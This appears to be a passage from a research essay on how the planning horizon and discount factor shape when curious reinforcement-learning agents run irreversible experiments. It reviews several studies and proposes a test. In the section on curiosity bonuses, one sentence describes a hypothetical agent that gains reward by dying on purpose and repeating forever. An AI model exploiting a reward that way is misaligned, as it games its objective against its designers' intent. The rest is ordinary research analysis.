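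This argument doesn't need the No Heaven assumption, and it doesn't require the agent to pull the lever soon. Worlds in which the lever changes only after a very large number of pulls tend to have low prior probabilities, so each later pull tends to offer less information and the agent can wait longer before making it. With a shorter list of worlds, the agent may have no reason to keep pulling. For example, if pulling the lever has the same 1% chance of being fatal in every world on the list and can reveal nothing else, a pull offers no information (own calculation).

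As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose giving up asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself but sometimes defers to a mentor, such as a human, who chooses its action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more about the world or about how the mentor behaves. They prove that Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Like the guarantee for Inq, this requires a bounded horizon.

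The mentor does not have to be an expert, but must avoid the dangers that worry the designer. The authors consider this more realistic in complex worlds than relying on a human to veto dangerous actions. A person may keep Mentee away from a complicated and unfamiliar course of action by never taking it, even if they could not recognise that it is dangerous. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Mentee outperformed asymptotically optimal agents in a simulated grid with traps, because those agents often fell into the traps.

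## What computed and trained curious agents do when the horizon changes

The convergence theorems do not establish when an agent runs an irreversible experiment. Simulations and trained agents could help to answer this, but most studies use only one discount factor or planning horizon, so they cannot show how a different one would change a curious agent's behavior.

### A planner in a world with a long corridor

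Sun and colleagues tested their method in a world of 60 states, where a corridor of 50 states connects two groups of five. In the corridor, the agent's two actions reliably move it one step in either direction. Inside the groups, the actions have random results whose probabilities the agent must learn. At the start, it assumes every action is equally likely to lead to any of the 60 states, and this prior carries as much weight as a single observation.

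They compared four strategies:

- Random exploration chooses each action with equal probability.
- Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from the rewards it has brought, receives the information gained at each step as its reward.
- Greedy exploration takes the action with the largest expected gain at the next step.
- The planner looks further ahead, using the simplification described earlier, in which the agent's current estimates stay fixed while it plans.

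In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the greedy agent and the planner both travelled back and forth between the two groups. The planner gathered information fastest, especially early on. The random agent had difficulty crossing the corridor because, once it enters, it has a 1 in 51 chance of reaching the far end before it falls back (own calculation).

The Q-learner never left its first group. Sun and colleagues explain that corridor moves always have the same result, so they yield almost no information after a few attempts. The planner makes the same moves, but it values them by what it expects to learn. The table compares the information yielded with the information expected for repeated attempts at one corridor move (own calculation).

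| Attempt | Expected gain beforehand, in nats | Actual gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Before the second attempt, the agent still assigns a 49% chance to ending up somewhere new, where it would learn a lot. The Q-learner's estimates follow the right-hand column, so it soon treats the corridor as worthless.

Sun and colleagues do not state the planner's discount factor or compare different values. The value could have made a large difference, because the far group is 51 steps away. With a factor of 0.9, one nat gained there is worth 0.005 nats at the near end of the corridor, and with a factor of 0.99 it is worth 0.60 (own calculation). The experiment therefore provides evidence from one run that planning ahead works better than three simpler strategies, but it does not measure the effect of the horizon.

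### How much the planner loses by fixing its estimates

An exact planner would take into account how each possible result would change its later estimates. Sun and colleagues prove that the error from ignoring these changes is at most

K / c²

where c is the smallest count for any action in any state, including the weight of the prior, and K depends only on the number of states and the discount factor.

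The square comes from two effects of a single new observation. First, it changes the expected gain from repeating an action. This gain is roughly proportional to 1/n after n observations, so one more observation changes it by about 1/n². Second, it changes the estimated probabilities of where the action leads by about 1/n. This change matters only in proportion to the information still available afterwards, which is at most proportional to 1/c, so the product is again of order 1/c². Discounting keeps the sum of these errors over all future steps finite.

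Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tosses the coin of unknown bias forever. With a count of 100, the simplified plan overestimates the value of continuing by about 0.0038 nats, or 8%. With a count of 1,000, the error is about 0.00004 nats, or 0.9% (own calculation). The relative error shrinks more slowly because the value also falls as the count grows.

The bound is useful only if c keeps growing. Sun and colleagues give the example of a world with two unconnected parts. The agent never visits one part, so the counts there stay at their starting values and the bound never improves. Their convergence proof therefore assumes that an agent acting at random could get from any state to any other. A one-way door breaks this assumption, so the proof does not cover worlds with irreversible experiments.

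The simplified plan can still choose correctly in such a world. If the agent can either toss the coin or run a final experiment about something else, the plan values tossing as if every later toss would gain as much as the next one. This gives the threshold r/(1 − γ), where r is that gain. The one-step stopping rule uses the same threshold, so the agent stops tossing at nearly the right time.

The simplified plan goes wrong when the safe and final experiments overlap. In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can read an eight-digit binary number one digit at a time or all at once in a final experiment. Because the plan holds the agent's estimates fixed, the agent values the single digits at 1 bit per step forever, or 10 bits after discounting. This makes it too patient, so it rejects the 8-bit final experiment and reads every digit separately, which is worth only 5.70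 bits (own calculation).

### The information-gain agent in a gridworld

Aslanides ran the information-gain maximiser in a 10-by-10 grid maze. One tile held a dispenser that paid a reward 75% of the time. The agent did not try to earn rewards, but it could use them to learn where the dispenser was. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The agent chose its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, with 600 samples per step, a horizon of six steps and a discount factor of 0.99.

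The agent's exploration of the maze depended on what it was uncertain about. When it had separate beliefs about every tile, it visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles. When it knew the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was, it visited an average of 77.2%, with a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points across runs.

In the second version there were 100 candidate worlds, so the agent could gain at most 6.64 bits of information (own calculation). Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. Its score was lower because it had less to learn and because of lucky early discoveries, so the score is not evidence that it explored badly.

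The entropy-seeker visited 72.7% and 65.9% of the tiles in the two versions. In the second version, it stayed at the dispenser after finding it, because the random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise.

The agent planned over a much shorter horizon than its discount factor suggests. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 230 steps, but the search covered only six, which hold 6% of the total discount weight. The sixth step weighs 95% as much as the first (own calculation), so the agent behaved almost like one with a six-step moving window. An agent with such a window can postpone a final experiment forever.

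*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains that the software uses the planning horizon in place of the effective horizon because, for most realistic discounts, tree search would need too much computation to cover the effective horizon.

Aslanides varied the planning horizon only for a reward-seeking agent that already knew its environment. The agent's performance was not very sensitive to the change. He considers this unsurprising, because a longer search needs exponentially more samples to be accurate, and he kept the number of samples the same. He used only one horizon for the information-gain agent. That agent could also retrace its steps through the maze, so it had no irreversible experiments to schedule.

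### Planning a fixed number of experiments together

Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses measurements for their expected information, often deals with fixed horizons. For example, a scientist may have the budget for ten measurements and want to learn as much as possible from all ten. The usual adaptive method is to update beliefs after each result and then search for the best next measurement, which takes substantial computation at every stage.

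In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) did this computation before the experiment by training a neural network to take in earlier results and output the next measurement. Each decision during the live experiment then takes milliseconds. They trained the network with estimates of information suited to a sequence of experiments, and report that it outperformed other strategies on several problems.

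Comparing a trained policy with a one-step method does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead. The trained policy can also do better because it approximates the expected information more accurately, or because the one-step method has to stop its search early. A cleaner comparison would use the same network and training method with objectives that cover one, two or more experiments.

Later methods still train policies in advance. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites Step-DAD, which does only part of the computation beforehand, and ALINE and JADAI, which train the choice of measurements together with the interpretation of their results. These methods differ in how they compute their choices, which does not by itself show how a system's first experiment would change if it had more experiments left.

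Sun and colleagues also point out that most work on experimental design considers questions that do not affect the environment, and so excludes irreversible experiments.

### Curiosity bonuses and the end of a game

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to choose actions, often in video games. Many agents trained this way receive a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations, and researchers have varied the horizon of such agents.

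*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks. The first has random, fixed weights and turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the agent's bonus. The error is usually large for new kinds of screen and falls as the agent sees similar ones. The numbers to be predicted contain no noise, because the first network always gives the same output for the same screen. The bonus is still a prediction error, not the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about its world.

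The main test of the method was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an agent has to avoid many deadly obstacles and may need hundreds of steps to reach the next reward. Losing a life and narrowly escaping an enemy were among the events that produced a large bonus.

When a player dies and the game restarts, the designer has to decide whether the agent's curiosity value should stop there. An episodic return counts nothing after the game ends, while a non-episodic return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her return ends with the game, dying counts as losing everything she could still discover, which may make her "overly risk averse", even though she would only have to replay the familiar opening.

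Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of curiosity per step, a manoeuvre has a 50% chance of killing it, and it needs 100 dull steps to get back to where it died. The table shows the expected loss from that risk (own calculation).

| Discount factor | Return ends at death | Return continues after restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 31.4 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 47.6 |

A longer horizon makes the episodic agent ten times as cautious. The other agent's expected loss is at most 50 units, because it loses only 100 steps when it dies.

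The experiments agree with the argument. Burda and colleagues trained agents with only the curiosity bonus, and the non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored more points than the episodic ones. Among the non-episodic agents, those with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99. One agent with the higher factor found 21 rooms. A factor of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of about 2,300 steps, ten times as long as 0.99 gives (own calculation).

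The discount had a different effect when Burda and colleagues added the game's own score as a second reward. The agent estimated future curiosity bonuses and future score separately, so each could have its own discount factor. A higher factor for the score improved performance, but a higher factor for curiosity reduced exploration, although it had helped when curiosity was the only reward. A possible reason is that the bonus shrinks as the second network learns, which makes estimates of distant bonuses go out of date. Burda and colleagues note that the bonus changes, but their experiment does not test whether this caused the difference.

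The score stayed episodic even when curiosity did not, because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the beginning, die on purpose and repeat this forever. With both discount factors at 0.99, agents found more rooms with non-episodic curiosity than with episodic curiosity, but the gain was smaller than when they trained on curiosity alone. Average scores were similar in the episodic and non-episodic versions.

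*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) removes the end-of-game signal for another reason. In many games, staying alive and scoring points go together, so an agent that avoids the end of the game may seem to play well because of that signal rather than curiosity. Without the signal, death becomes an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death often is boring, since it returns the agent to screens it has already seen.

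Neither study tests an irreversible experiment, because after a restart the agent keeps what it has learned and can try again. Ending the return at death makes the agent too cautious only because death in the game is temporary. For a robot that destroys itself, a future value of zero would be correct and the resulting caution would be justified.

Other work sets the discount for curiosity without testing alternatives. *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses the same bonus and discounts both it and the game's reward by a factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 767 steps (own calculation).

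### A permanent choice at the start

The closest case to an irreversible experiment is a mathematical example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps responding to the agent's buttons with random colours, without revealing whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

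The agent assigns probability ½ to the alarm never ringing. If the alarm does ring, each possible delay is half as likely as the one before, so the information budget is 2 bits. After startup, the machine alternates between showing the display and reporting whether the alarm is ringing. The table shows how much the agent expects to have learned in each mode (own calculation).

| Observations | Inspection mode, in bits | Play mode, in bits |
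|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.500 | 0.811 |
| 5 | 1.750 | 1.299 |
| 21 | 1.999 | 1.993 |
| Unlimited | 2.000 | 2.000 |

An information-gain maximiser chooses inspection for every fixed horizon and every discount factor below 1, because inspecting yields more information by every point in time. This advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. With unlimited time and no discounting, the agent is indifferent to whether it inspects, because a long enough silence would convince it that the alarm will never ring. So it may permanently give up the inspection, even though no finite period of silence can rule out a later alarm. In this case, a longer horizon does not make the agent more careful with an experiment it can run only once.

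A longer horizon can also lead a novelty-seeker away from information. The same paper analyses a bonus that is larger for observations the agent has seen less often. At any fixed horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection because the active display provides more variety. An increase in novelty-seeking over a longer horizon is therefore weak evidence about an information-gain maximiser, which limits what we can conclude from the *Montezuma's Revenge* results.

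The alarm example varies the horizon of a pure information-seeker that faces a permanent choice. But the agent must choose at startup and keeps learning in either mode, so it cannot decide how long to delay an experiment that would end its learning.

### How to test the threshold rule

None of these studies varies the horizon of a pure information-seeker that can choose when to run an experiment that ends its learning. Such a study would be easy to set up. Suppose an agent has a supply of safe experiments that each reveal one new bit, and one experiment that reveals twelve unrelated bits. The agent knows these rules but not the values of the bits. In one version, the agent can still run the safe experiments after the 12-bit experiment, while in another, the 12-bit experiment ends all learning.

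The table gives the step at which an exact planner should run the 12-bit experiment (own calculation).

| Planning rule | Safe experiments remain available | Ends learning, 20 safe experiments | Ends learning, 200 safe experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 1 | 21 | 201 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 201 |
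| No discount, deadline at step 15 | any | 15 | 15 |

Comparing the last two columns would test whether a finite budget makes the agent hurry. Under the threshold rule, raising the budget from 32 to 212 bits should not change which experiments come first. If it did, the rule would be incomplete.

Testing a trained agent would take more care than testing an exact planner. With a discount factor of 0.9, running the final experiment at once is worth 12 bits and running it after one safe experiment is worth 11.8, so errors of a few tenths of a bit in the agent's estimates could reverse its choice. The test should therefore also include final experiments worth much more or much less than the 10-bit threshold. The return would have to stop when the final experiment ends the agent's learning, as in the episodic setting, which Burda and colleagues found made agents too cautious in games. The agent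 also couldn't be allowed to restart with its memory intact, because the experiment would then no longer be final.
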